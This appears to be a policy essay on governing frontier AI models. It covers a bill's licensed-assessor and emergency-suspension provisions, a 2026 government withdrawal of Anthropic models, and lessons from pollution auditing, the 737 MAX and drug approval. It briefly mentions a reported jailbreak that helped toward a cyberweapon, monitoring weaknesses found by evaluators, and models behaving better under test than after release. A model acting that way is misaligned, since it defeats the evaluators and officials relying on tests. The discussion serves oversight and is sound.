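The lower revenue limit in section 4 would cover a laboratory that spends heavily before it sells much. The state laws could miss such a laboratory, and so could section 5. For example, a developer that had spent $12 billion on AI and earned $4 billion would need a compliance audit under section 5 but no adequacy assessment, however dangerous its models were.

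An organisation that wants to assess the largest developers would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. To apply, it would submit a plan explaining which tests it would use, how it would keep them up to date, and how it would prescribe corrections and check that the developer had made them. The Under Secretary would have to find that the applicant was independent of the AI industry and that every part of the plan was adequate.

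The assessor would examine the framework, the company's governance, and how the company monitors and reduces risks. The assessment would cover internal use as well as released models. The company would have to give the assessor prompt access to unredacted documents, staff and systems, and the assessor would have to report any material limits on that access. These powers are much stronger than any in the state laws.

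The standard is looser than it looks. The assessor must judge whether the company has achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation", meaning that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose Larkfield's model would bring $2 billion in benefits but, with its leaky filter, add a 1 in 50 chance of an attack that does $20 billion in harm. The expected harm is $400 million, a fifth of the benefits, so the release could pass.

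The same release was unreasonable under Learned Hand's test, because waiting would have cost only half as much as the expected harm. The bill's definition compares the risk with the benefits of the whole model instead of with the cost of one more precaution, so a very useful model could meet the standard while posing a danger that the company could cheaply remove. The Commerce Department could partly fix this when it writes the minimum requirements for assessments.

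### Can a company refuse a correction?

Suppose Larkfield is large enough for section 5 to apply, and its assessor reports on 1 September that the filter is inadequate and needs ten more weeks of work. The assessor must send the report to the company and the Under Secretary at the same time, so Larkfield can't soften it first. The bill then gives everyone a timetable:

1. By 15 September, 14 days after receiving the report, Larkfield must tell the assessor in writing what it has done or intends to do about the recommended corrections.
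2. Within seven days of that reply, and so by 22 September, the assessor must give a signed opinion on whether those actions are adequate.
3. By 1 October, 30 days after receiving the report, Larkfield must send the Under Secretary a summary of the findings, including the assessor's opinion. By the same date it must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

Larkfield plans to release the model on 1 October. Section 5 doesn't stop the release if Larkfield replies that it will monitor the filter but won't delay the launch, even if the assessor calls this reply inadequate.

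The bill lists the parts of section 5 that a company can be fined for breaking. They include the duties to hire an assessor, give it access, respond to its recommendations and publish its reports. A company that ignored the deadline or misrepresented its plans could face a fine for every day the violation continued. But the list doesn't include a duty to carry out a recommended correction, so refusing one is not in itself a violation.

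An official could still try to use two phrases in the bill to make some corrections compulsory. Section 5 mentions "corrective action obligations" in passing, and section 3 requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". However, the phrase in section 3 appears among the rules for licensing assessors, so it may refer to assessors correcting their own methods.

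Another clause suggests that the drafters expected companies to sometimes refuse assessors' recommendations. The Under Secretary must revoke an assessor's licence if models it has verified turn out to be inadequately protected, unless the assessor shows that it found the problem and recommended an adequate solution that the company failed to carry out.

If the company refused to make the correction, officials would know and could order another assessment to check the findings or see whether the company had since made it. If the assessor thought the danger was imminent, it would have to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could issue an emergency order. If a weakness was serious but not imminently dangerous, the main consequence for the company would be embarrassment. Even that could be limited, because the company may redact details of its "risk-prevention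 mechanisms", such as a leaky filter. Officials could challenge an excessive redaction, but the Under Secretary would have 30 days to decide.

The six-month schedule isn't tied to releases either. An assessor can report more often, and must send a supplementary report within seven days of deciding that a new ability or a change to a model has overturned an earlier finding. But a company that finishes a new model between reports doesn't have to wait for anyone's opinion before selling it.

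### Assessors inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Some companies have given outside auditors access without being legally required to. At first they kept considerable control over what the auditors could publish. METR (2026) evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol that June with access to the model's raw reasoning and to a version without some of its usual restrictions. It worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the published account. METR disclosed these terms at the top of the post, but readers still couldn't know whether OpenAI had asked for anything to be left out.

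METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes a pilot earlier that year in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR broader access, letting it study their most capable internal models. METR stated that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. A statement like this is useful because readers can't judge what a redacted passage might have changed.

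Another METR review led to changes in Anthropic's account of its own risks. METR examined the section of Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report on models that automate AI research. According to *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages missing from the public version, a draft of Anthropic's internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. In May, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to revise the public report along the lines the update described. By then, Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable model the section covered, had been on sale for about three months.

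In October 2026 Anthropic gave six METR employees access similar to that of its own staff, as it announced in *An update on independent evaluators*. Anthropic can require narrow redactions in their reports but can't veto them. Its other outside evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish. OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes its own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

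These assessors can learn about a problem while a model is still in training, when it is easiest to fix. They can also see whether a company reaches a conclusion before or after it runs the tests, which a yearly auditor would have to reconstruct from documents. Managers who know that METR will publish its view may decide to fix a filter rather than defend it.

But neither company is known to have given its assessors the power to stop a release, or to have promised to wait for their findings. And if an assessor finds a flaw in September but can't publish until December, the company can release the model in October and sell it through the autumn before customers learn of the flaw.

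Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Their access is closer to an examiner's than their authority is. A bank examiner works for a government agency that can order the bank to change what it does, and the bank can't send the examiner away. METR is at Anthropic by invitation. It has had a policy of not taking payment from AI companies for its evaluations, although it has accepted free model access and computing credits, so it has less to lose financially from a harsh report than an ordinary auditor. But it could still lose its access, which it needs to study frontier models.

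OpenAI says it patched some of the monitoring weaknesses that METR and Redwood Research found. No outside assessor is yet publicly known to have caused a frontier developer to delay or cancel a release, but the embedded arrangements are only weeks old, and a successful objection might never become public.

### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on who should choose and pay an auditor comes from factories in India. The state of Gujarat requires many polluting factories to hire a private auditor, who measures their emissions and reports to the state regulator. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues randomly placed about half of 473 factories under new auditing rules for two years and left the rest under the old ones (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013).

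| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The factory | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The factory | A central fund, at a fixed rate |
| Checks on the auditor | No systematic checks | Independent engineers repeated some of the measurements |
| Reward for accuracy | None | Extra pay for accurate readings in the second year |

Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine particles in smoke. Independent measurements showed that 59% did. A suspicious number of the auditors' readings fell just below the limit.

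Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution standard. Some auditors worked under the old and new rules at the same time, and they reported more truthfully under the new ones. So the new rules didn't reduce false reports simply by attracting auditors who were more honest.

The factories then cut their pollution by an average of about 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the typical spread between factories. The dirtiest ones made most of the reductions. The regulator could close a factory and tended to reserve its harshest penalties for extreme polluters, so the dirtiest factories had the most to lose from an honest reading.

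The experiment changed several rules at once, so its results don't show how much of the improvement came from choosing auditors at random and how much from checking their work. Pollution is also easier to measure than the risk from an AI model. A second engineer can check a reading by putting a probe in the same chimney, but nobody can repeat a measurement of how likely a biological attack is. Some parts of an AI assessment can be repeated, though. A second team could send the same 10,000 dangerous requests to Larkfield's filter and count how many got through.

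In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (2018), Duflo and colleagues reported another experiment in Gujarat, in which the regulator doubled its inspections of some factories and chose the extra visits at random. Those factories complied only slightly more often. The researchers thought this was because random visits found fewer extreme polluters than the visits inspectors chose themselves. For AI, this suggests that an assessor should be free to pursue a suspicious result instead of working through a fixed list.

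### The 737 MAX

The auditors in Gujarat came from outside the factories, but the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets aircraft makers' own employees approve much of the design work on its behalf. Boeing used this system for the 737 MAX. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor led a flight-control program called MCAS to push the nose down repeatedly.

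In 2020, the House transportation committee published *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX*, its investigation of how the aircraft was certified. The FAA used to appoint the company engineers who acted on its behalf, and they dealt with the FAA directly. By the time of the MAX, Boeing chose these engineers and they reported to Boeing managers. In a 2016 company survey, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure, and 29% said they worried about what would happen if they reported it.

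Some of these employees knew about the danger. One asked in 2015 whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor. Several knew that a test pilot in a simulator had taken more than ten seconds to respond to a mistaken MCAS activation and had considered the result catastrophic. The committee found that none of them told the FAA about the test. Boeing also had a strong commercial reason to make MCAS look unimportant, because it had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training for the MAX.

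Important FAA staff also didn't know that Boeing had made MCAS much more powerful during development. In 2019, an international panel of aviation authorities, the Joint Authorities Technical Review, concluded that separate groups had received information about MCAS in fragments, which made it hard for anyone to see its full effect.

Delegation had advantages. Boeing's engineers knew the aircraft far better than officials did, and the FAA couldn't have hired enough people to replace them. US airlines had also gone almost a decade with very few passenger deaths while the FAA relied on delegation. After the crashes, Congress kept the system, but in 2020 it required the FAA to approve the individual employees who act on the agency's behalf and forbade companies to interfere with them.

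### Who should choose the assessor?

The FRONTIER Act would avoid several of Boeing's problems. Its assessors would not be the developer's employees, and their reports would reach the government without passing through the company's managers. The assessor would have to report again if a change to a model overturned an earlier conclusion, as the change to MCAS should have done. But the Under Secretary would still need staff who could understand the reports and combine their findings.

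The bill is weaker on the problem in Gujarat, because the developer would choose its own auditor and assessor. Section 4 bars the developer and auditor from having a financial interest in each other, and bars the developer from tying the auditor's pay to the result. Illinois has the same rules. They prevent an obvious bribe, but a company can still hire a firm known for being lenient and replace one it finds too strict. Section 5 has no payment rule for assessors and leaves it to the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and on disclosing assessors' sources of funding.

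The pressure on assessors could be greater than in Gujarat, where an auditor could look for work at hundreds of factories. Only a handful of AI developers would need an adequacy assessment. An assessor with two clients might lose half its income if Larkfield dropped it for criticising the company's filter, and it would have few other developers to approach for work.

Assessors' main reason to be strict is the risk of losing their licence. An assessor that approves a dangerous model can lose it, while one that identifies the danger is protected even if the company ignores the warning. But the threat depends on somebody discovering the mistake, and a model's weakness may remain hidden for years. The bill also protects licensed assessors from lawsuits over disasters, except in cases of wilful misconduct. That might encourage more firms to become assessors, but it removes another reason to be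 careful.

Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a wider system of licensed private regulators. As Gallagher describes it, the government would set the outcomes, and competing private bodies under its supervision would develop the technical methods for achieving them. Competition could produce better tests than a government office would write. Dean Ball's *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) proposes a similar but voluntary system, in which companies that joined would be protected from some lawsuits over customers' misuse. In both systems, regulators would compete for the companies they regulate, so the government would have to stop them from attracting companies by being lenient.

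Virginia's legislature considered licensing independent assessors in 2026 but ordered a study of the idea instead, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* (2026).

Congress could instead copy the Gujarat experiment more closely. The Commerce Department could collect a fee from the largest developers, assign each an assessor from the licensed pool, and pay the assessor a fixed rate. It could also have a second assessor repeat a random sample of the tests. The bill already lets the Under Secretary order extra assessments to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, but it doesn't require any. Congress would probably have to amend the bill to let officials assign assessors, because it currently requires developers to hire their own.

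Random assignment has drawbacks when there are so few qualified firms. An assessor might receive a company whose systems it doesn't understand, and changing assessors often would expose each developer's secrets to more people. Officials could reduce both problems by assigning an assessor for several years and choosing only among those with the right expertise. TechNet's worry about subjective judgements would remain, because an independent assessor can still misjudge the risk.

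Honest auditing changed what Gujarat's factories did partly because the regulator could shut them down. If the Commerce Department assigned and paid Larkfield's assessor, Larkfield would probably receive a more truthful opinion of its filter on 22 September, but under section 5 it could still release the model on 1 October.

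## Can a government hold back or withdraw a model?

In June 2026 the US government made Anthropic withdraw two models and asked OpenAI to hold back three. Both companies objected but complied. These are the clearest known cases of outsiders changing what a frontier developer released. But neither company could have looked up the standard its models were supposed to meet.

### From a voluntary review to a forced withdrawal

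On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It directed security agencies to develop classified tests of models' hacking ability, and put the director of the National Security Agency in charge of deciding which models were capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". The agencies also had 60 days to design a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to such models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. According to the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, the administration had planned a 90-day period until industry leaders argued that it would slow them down against China. The order states that nothing in this part authorises mandatory licensing or preclearance.

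Ten days later, at 5:21 p.m. on a Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the department required the company to stop all foreign nationals, anywhere in the world and including its own employees, from using Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't reliably tell which users were foreign, so it switched off both models for everyone that night. It had launched Fable three days earlier, after the US government and others helped test the model's safeguards.

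The government and Anthropic disagree about what prompted the letter. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) relays the government's case as described by David Sacks, a former White House adviser. In his account, a trusted partner of both sides, reportedly Amazon, had found a jailbreak that could help someone get a cyberweapon working. The administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and used export controls only when the company refused. Anthropic says the jailbreak amounted to asking Fable to read some code and repair its flaws. The company says this turned up a few minor, known weaknesses that other models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without a jailbreak. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, notes that the government relied on verbal evidence and that nobody reported an expert evaluation, so outsiders can't tell who was right.

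Reddie's *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (2026) reports that on 26 June the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, allowed a list of US companies and agencies to use Mythos 5. Four days later he lifted the remaining controls, and Fable was back on sale worldwide on 1 July, according to Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026).

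Also on 26 June, OpenAI released its new GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners, at the government's request, instead of to everyone as it had planned. It told the government which partners were taking part. There were about 20, according to a Bloomberg report relayed by The Stack. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says that this kind of process shouldn't become the long-term default, but that agreeing to it was the best way to reach a broad release within weeks. The administration cleared that release by 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

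Officials finished the voluntary framework in early August and went through it with invited companies, but the White House decided not to publish it. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) learned some of its contents from people at the meetings. The framework excludes models with published weights and covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities and national security risks, but it defines neither term clearly. During the 30-day review, a company would keep the model in a high-security environment and limit its own employees' access, so the framework applies to internal use as well as release. By September, even the companies that had seen it were essentially relying on memory, according to a later Axios report, also titled *Scoop* (2026). In mid-October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the framework covered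 and who was allowed to read it.

### Orders without a standard

In these cases, the companies said what they would otherwise have done. Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model, and OpenAI had planned a launch for that day. With safety frameworks, outsiders mostly have to guess whether a company would have acted the same way without one.

The government got these results within hours in Anthropic's case and apparently by asking in OpenAI's. But OpenAI had just seen the government impose controls on Anthropic's models. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, argues that those controls were an implicit threat to every other developer, which made the "voluntary" system voluntary in name only.

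The government didn't give companies a rule they could prepare for. Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) claims that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model cleared. Larkfield, the invented developer, can plan ahead if it knows what its filter must achieve, but all it can do in response to a letter on a Friday evening is switch the model off. An unpredictable regulator may still make developers more cautious, but only about whatever they think officials dislike, which may have little to do with danger.

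### Is using a model an export?

Export controls let the Commerce Department require a licence before an American company sends certain items abroad. The department usually does this by publishing a rule, but it can also impose the requirement at once by sending one company a private "is informed" letter. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that the department has often used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but had never sent one as broad as the Anthropic directive.

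Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds several problems with the letter. The letter cited a rule on military-intelligence users in a defined set of countries, such as Russia and China, but it covered every foreign national, including those of allied countries. It also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

The harder question is whether letting someone use a model counts as an export. The law treats releasing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But someone who uses Fable sees only its answers, not its weights or code, and the department has classified cloud computing as a service outside these rules. The department's best reply is that a foreign laboratory can copy some of a model's abilities by asking it a huge number of questions and training another model on the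 answers. The essay points out that engineers can also, with effort, reconstruct source code from finished software, yet the rules don't treat sharing finished software with a foreigner in the United States as an export.

Rozenshtein is more sympathetic and calls the legal authority plausible, because an answer that helps someone build a hacking tool might itself count as controlled technology. That would justify blocking such answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign use only if Anthropic's filters couldn't be trusted to catch them. He also notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests that existing law doesn't cover it.

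A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, but the department lifted the controls a week later, so the courts had little time to rule. The government remains free to send a similar letter at any time.

### Why a government might have to act first

If Sacks's account is right, hundreds of millions of people had access to a tool that helped build cyberweapons, and its maker had declined to withdraw it. Writing a rule would have taken months. Even the Center for American Progress accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Anthropic also wants the government to be able to block unsafe models through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

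A short suspension can be worthwhile even if the evidence is too weak to justify a permanent ban. Suppose someone reports a jailbreak that defeats Larkfield's filter. Switching the model off for 19 days, the length of time Fable was unavailable, costs the company $95 million at $5 million a day. If the attack that officials fear would do $20 billion in harm, the suspension is worthwhile when its chance of preventing the attack is better than 1 in 210.

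That calculation leaves out what customers lose. Some of Mythos's users were defenders looking for vulnerabilities in their own systems, and the order cut them off along with everyone else. The calculation also assumes that officials are trying to prevent an attack rather than punish a company. The argument for speed therefore supports a power that expires quickly and is reviewed by someone other than the officials who use it.

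### Section 8 of the FRONTIER Act

The FRONTIER Act, a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an "imminent catastrophic risk". An order could stop a training run or stop a company's engineers from using an unreleased model. It would also cover later versions of the model and, unless the order said otherwise, new models trained largely on its outputs.

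The bill defines a catastrophic risk much as SB 53 does, as a "foreseeable and material risk" of a disaster above a certain size. The risk is imminent if it is "present or impending". The disaster itself doesn't have to be imminent, so the phrase is broader than it sounds. If a model goes on sale next week with a filter that lets some dangerous requests through, that could qualify even if nobody is known to be planning an attack. The bill doesn't say how likely a disaster has to be for the risk to count as material.

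Suppose Larkfield tells its assessor that it will launch on 1 October without fixing the filter. On 28 September the Secretary orders Larkfield not to release the model unless the filter lets through at most 1 in 100 dangerous requests. The bill allows conditions like this.

1. The provisional order takes effect on 28 September, when Larkfield receives it. The Secretary needs only a preliminary determination of the risk, but must first give Larkfield a chance to respond or fix the problem, unless there is no time.
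2. Larkfield has until 8 October to ask for a hearing, and the Secretary then has 30 days to decide. The Secretary must show Larkfield the evidence and prove that it is adequate.
3. The provisional order lapses by 12 November at the latest. It ends sooner if the Secretary replaces it with a final order, or seven days after the Secretary's decision on the hearing.
4. A final order needs a written finding with the facts and reasons behind it. It lasts up to 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding.

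Larkfield's engineers finish the new filter on 10 November, a fix that the rest of the bill could not have guaranteed. The Secretary must then rescind the order because Larkfield has met its conditions.

The penalties are large enough to matter. Each day of violation could cost Larkfield up to $10 million, twice what it loses by waiting, and it can't hide a public launch. A court would have to order it to comply, and managers who wilfully broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

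Except for constitutional claims, no court could review a provisional order until the Secretary had issued a final one. A federal court in Washington could then overturn the final order only if it was unlawful or arbitrary, and the order would normally stay in force during the case. The government's 18 days of controls on Anthropic would have ended before a judge could review them. The hearing offers some protection, but the Secretary picks the hearing officer and makes the decision. The bill requires the Secretary to publish final orders, but not provisional ones, and to send every order to Congress within three days.

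Section 8 would also be the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. Lawmakers probably had in mind what happened in June. But officials could still restrict a model under another law by giving a different reason, such as military intelligence, which the letter to Anthropic cited.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and periodically assess developers and their models. Developers could pay the evaluators, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. An evaluator that found an imminent risk would have to report it within 72 hours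 of finishing the assessment. The government would then have to persuade a judge in Washington before it could stop the model, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* (2026).

| | June 2026 directive | FRONTIER Act, section 8 | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the government must show | No published test | A present or impending risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | A foreseeable, imminent risk on the same scale, from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control |
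| Who decides | The Commerce Department | The Commerce Secretary | A judge |
| When the model stops | At once | At once | After the judge agrees |

Safety advocates reacted angrily. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) called the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and said it would arguably make a dangerous model harder to stop than it is now. The draft would also override some state laws. Anthropic said the wording of that provision was "not precise enough" and would be rewritten, according to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026).

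Hashim's comparison with the present is fair only if the export-control letter was legal, because the draft would replace the power that letter relied on. American courts can also act quickly, issuing a temporary restraining order within hours when someone shows them an emergency. Proof is a bigger difficulty than speed, because a judge who sees results as ambiguous as those of Anthropic's trial on biological weapons will probably leave the model on sale.

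Anthropic would benefit from this as a seller of models, but what happened in June also gives it good reason to want a judge involved. Congress could give each side most of what it wants by letting the Secretary stop a model immediately and requiring the government to defend the order before a judge within, say, 14 days. Federal courts already apply that limit to restraining orders issued without hearing the other side, although they can extend it.

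### What drug approval changed

Under both bills and the EU's withdrawal power, a model goes on sale unless officials notice a danger and act. Prior approval instead keeps a product off the market unless someone can show that it is safe enough.

The US government gained the power to hold back new drugs gradually. In 1937 a company sold a liquid medicine made with a poisonous solvent, which killed more than 100 people. No law required the company to test it for safety. The FDA could seize it only because the label called it an "elixir", which falsely implied that it contained alcohol. As in June 2026, officials responded to an emergency with whatever law was available. In 1938 Congress required drug makers to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug, but they could start selling after 60 days if the FDA hadn't objected.

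In September 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide, a sedative already popular in Europe. The FDA's reviewer, Frances Kelsey, thought the evidence was poor. Because she couldn't prove that the drug was dangerous, a law like section 8 would have given her no grounds for an order. But she could keep asking for better data, and the review period restarted each time she found the application incomplete. By late 1961 doctors had linked the drug to severe birth defects, which affected an estimated 10,000 or more babies worldwide. The FDA counted 17 in the United States. Those cases came partly from a gap in the law, which let the company give doctors more than 2.5 million tablets for "trials" while it waited for approval.

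Congress closed that gap in 1962. It also required makers to show through well-controlled studies that a drug worked, and barred them from selling it until the FDA approved it. The FDA later reviewed 3,443 products it had cleared for safety alone and found 1,051 of them ineffective.

The requirement still changes decisions. In *Scientific and Regulatory Reasons for Delay and Denial of FDA Approval* (2014), Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA examined 302 applications for new drugs. The agency approved half of them at the first attempt. It approved another 71 after the maker tried again, typically more than a year later, and 80 were still unapproved when the study ended. Their makers had spent years on those 80 drugs and presumably believed in them, and could have sold them all under a law that required only disclosure.

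Regulators don't catch every danger before they approve a product. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it five years later because it caused heart attacks.

### What the delay costs

A patient who dies waiting for a good drug attracts less attention than one who dies from a bad drug, so an agency has reason to approve drugs too slowly. Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell from about 40 a year before the 1962 law to about 16 afterwards, and concluded that the law had done patients more harm than good. The law wasn't the only cause, since the number of new drugs also fell in Britain, though by less.

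Better evidence comes from the FDA, which approved drugs much faster after drug makers began paying fees in 1992 that let it hire more reviewers. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA* (2008), Philipson, Berndt and colleagues estimated that patients gained 140,000 to 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner. They estimated that patients lost at most 56,000 years of life to drugs that the FDA approved in this period and that later proved unsafe. Much of the earlier waiting, which was mostly due to a shortage of staff, had therefore added very little safety.

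Faster review also carries risks, however. The fees came with deadlines, and Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn found in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (2008) that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have safety problems later. A 30-day review of AI models could have the same effect.

### How much of this would work for AI?

The burden of proof would carry over to an approval law for AI, but the proof would have to be mainly about safeguards and measured abilities. Neither Larkfield nor anyone else can show that a model won't contribute to an attack, so a law that demanded this proof would ban every frontier model. Larkfield can show that its filter stops 99 in 100 dangerous requests. The regulator would have to decide which safeguards and measured abilities were acceptable.

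Timing the review would be harder. The FDA aims to review an ordinary new drug in about ten months, and a patent lets the maker profit from the drug for years afterwards. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 in June and released its successor, GPT-6 Astra, in early September, so a ten-month review would clear models that had already been replaced. A 30-day review would cost Larkfield $150 million if it began when the model was finished, but almost nothing if it ran alongside the company's own final tests. To spare companies that cost, the regulator would have to start work during training.

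Developers often change a model within months, while a pill stays the same for decades. Google showed with Deep Think how easily a company can treat a big change as a small one. AI regulators could borrow from drug law, which requires a maker to get approval before a major change to how it produces a drug, give notice of a moderate one, and list minor ones in a yearly report. But a small change in training can greatly affect what a model can do, so the regulator might have to sort updates by test results instead of by what the developer altered.

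**Internal use.** A drug company doesn't benefit from using its own drugs, but an AI developer gains a lot from using an unreleased model. A rule on sales alone would therefore leave the developer free to use a dangerous model indefinitely. Chatham House similarly argues that restrictions just before release don't slow the development of more capable models. The closest thing in drug law is the rule for human trials. A drug maker must notify the FDA 30 days before starting a trial, and the FDA can put the trial on hold. A law could likewise require a developer to give notice before its staff use a new model widely.

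The FDA can ask for a randomised trial, which almost everyone in medicine accepts, but AI has no equivalent test. A model might also behave better during a test than after release, and people may try to trick it into doing harm. Drugs present neither problem. Tests for hacking are further along than tests for most other dangers. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* argues that the June order, while ruling out an "FDA for AI", builds the government benchmark that a mandatory system would need. Keeping the benchmark classified stops companies from training their models to pass it, but also makes it harder for them to know whether their models will pass.

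**Agency skill.** The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has examined models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release since 2024, with the companies' consent, according to the James Madison Institute. Refusing a licence takes more skill than testing a model, because the agency would have to defend its decision against a company whose engineers know the model far better. Kelsey could say no because she understood the data and the law let her wait. An agency with few experts would either approve whatever it received or delay applications, and the FDA before 1992 shows the harm that such delays cause.

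The case for licensing is therefore strongest for a few dangers that the government can already measure, in models from a few very large developers. Beyond those, an approval law passed today would let officials block models before they knew how to decide which ones to block.

### Political abuse, foreign rivals and capture

The events of June are also the best argument against giving a government this power, because they show how officials could abuse it. The administration had been fighting Anthropic since February, when the company refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons and the Pentagon labelled it a "supply chain risk". Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the export controls. The Center for American Progress imagines a president giving his own party early access to a new model before an election, or approving a company his family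 has invested in while its rival waits. The James Madison Institute worries that officials could hold a model back until its maker changed answers they disliked.

Supporters of a statute can reply that the lack of a licensing law didn't protect Anthropic. It left the government free to act without published criteria, a deadline or a hearing. R Street, which opposes such controls, warns that the June letter is now a tool for every future administration. A law like section 8 would at least take away some of that power.

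This reply works better for emergency orders than for prior approval. An official who wants to stop a model under section 8 has to sign an order, give reasons and send it to Congress, but under an approval law the official can stop one by doing nothing. Congress could treat silence as approval after a fixed period, as the 1938 drug law did, but a lazy or frightened agency would then let every model through. It might be safer to let the company ask a judge to force a decision when the period ends.

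Opponents also say that controls help China. Stratfor, a geopolitical analysis firm, thinks the limits on releases and exports threaten to slow American innovation and benefit Chinese rivals. Some of the damage may come from uncertainty rather than delay. The EU gained access to Mythos in early June and lost it days later. Just Security's *The Mythos Recall and Washington’s Missing AI Safety Playbook* reports that Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, responded that a country dependent on others' technology "can be unplugged overnight". Foreign customers could plan around a published rule with a 30-day limit much more easily than around a secret one.

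How much a delay matters depends on how far ahead American developers are. If they lead by several months, a one-month review would use up part of that lead, and a ten-month review could use up all of it. A review of releases alone would let them keep building the next model during the review, which protects their lead but limits how much the review can improve safety. An American licence couldn't recall a Chinese model whose weights people have already downloaded. The government could stop American companies from selling access to it, but criminals could still run their own copies.

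The remaining worry is that large companies will come to control the system. They can afford lawyers and months of testing, and a regulator with too few experts will rely on theirs. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) argues that this has already begun, because only large companies have read the White House's framework. It would help to require approval only from developers that had spent $10 billion on AI, as with the FRONTIER Act's assessments. Start-ups would then face no new costs, though they could still build something dangerous. Publishing the rules would help more. The government can keep its hacking tests secret and still publish what result triggers a review, how long the review lasts and who makes the decision.

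## What would make company leaders heed a safety objection?

The engineers who test a model usually learn of a danger before any auditor or official does. Their warning affects the launch only if someone in the company has the power to block the launch, or if managers would lose more than they gain by ignoring the warning.

### Who can refuse a launch

OpenAI has the internal veto that outsiders know most about. In September 2024 it made its Safety and Security Committee an independent committee of the board, chaired by Zico Kolter, who heads the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University. OpenAI said its leaders would brief the committee on safety tests for major models, and that the committee and the full board could delay a release. Sam Altman, the chief executive, left the committee that year.

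Two state attorneys general strengthened this arrangement in October 2025. OpenAI began as a nonprofit and wanted to turn the business it controlled into a public benefit corporation, which pursues profit alongside a stated public purpose. Officials in Delaware, its legal home, and in California supervise charities and could have gone to court to stop the change. They agreed not to object, on conditions that appear in the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) and the California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025):

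- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission of making advanced AI benefit all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee belongs to the nonprofit, and a contract must give it an approval right over the company's actions on safety and security.
- The committee can require safeguards or halt a release even when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it.
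- The committee's chair may not be a director of the company, but may attend all its board meetings and must receive any safety information the directors get.
- The nonprofit must warn California before it materially changes the committee's authority.

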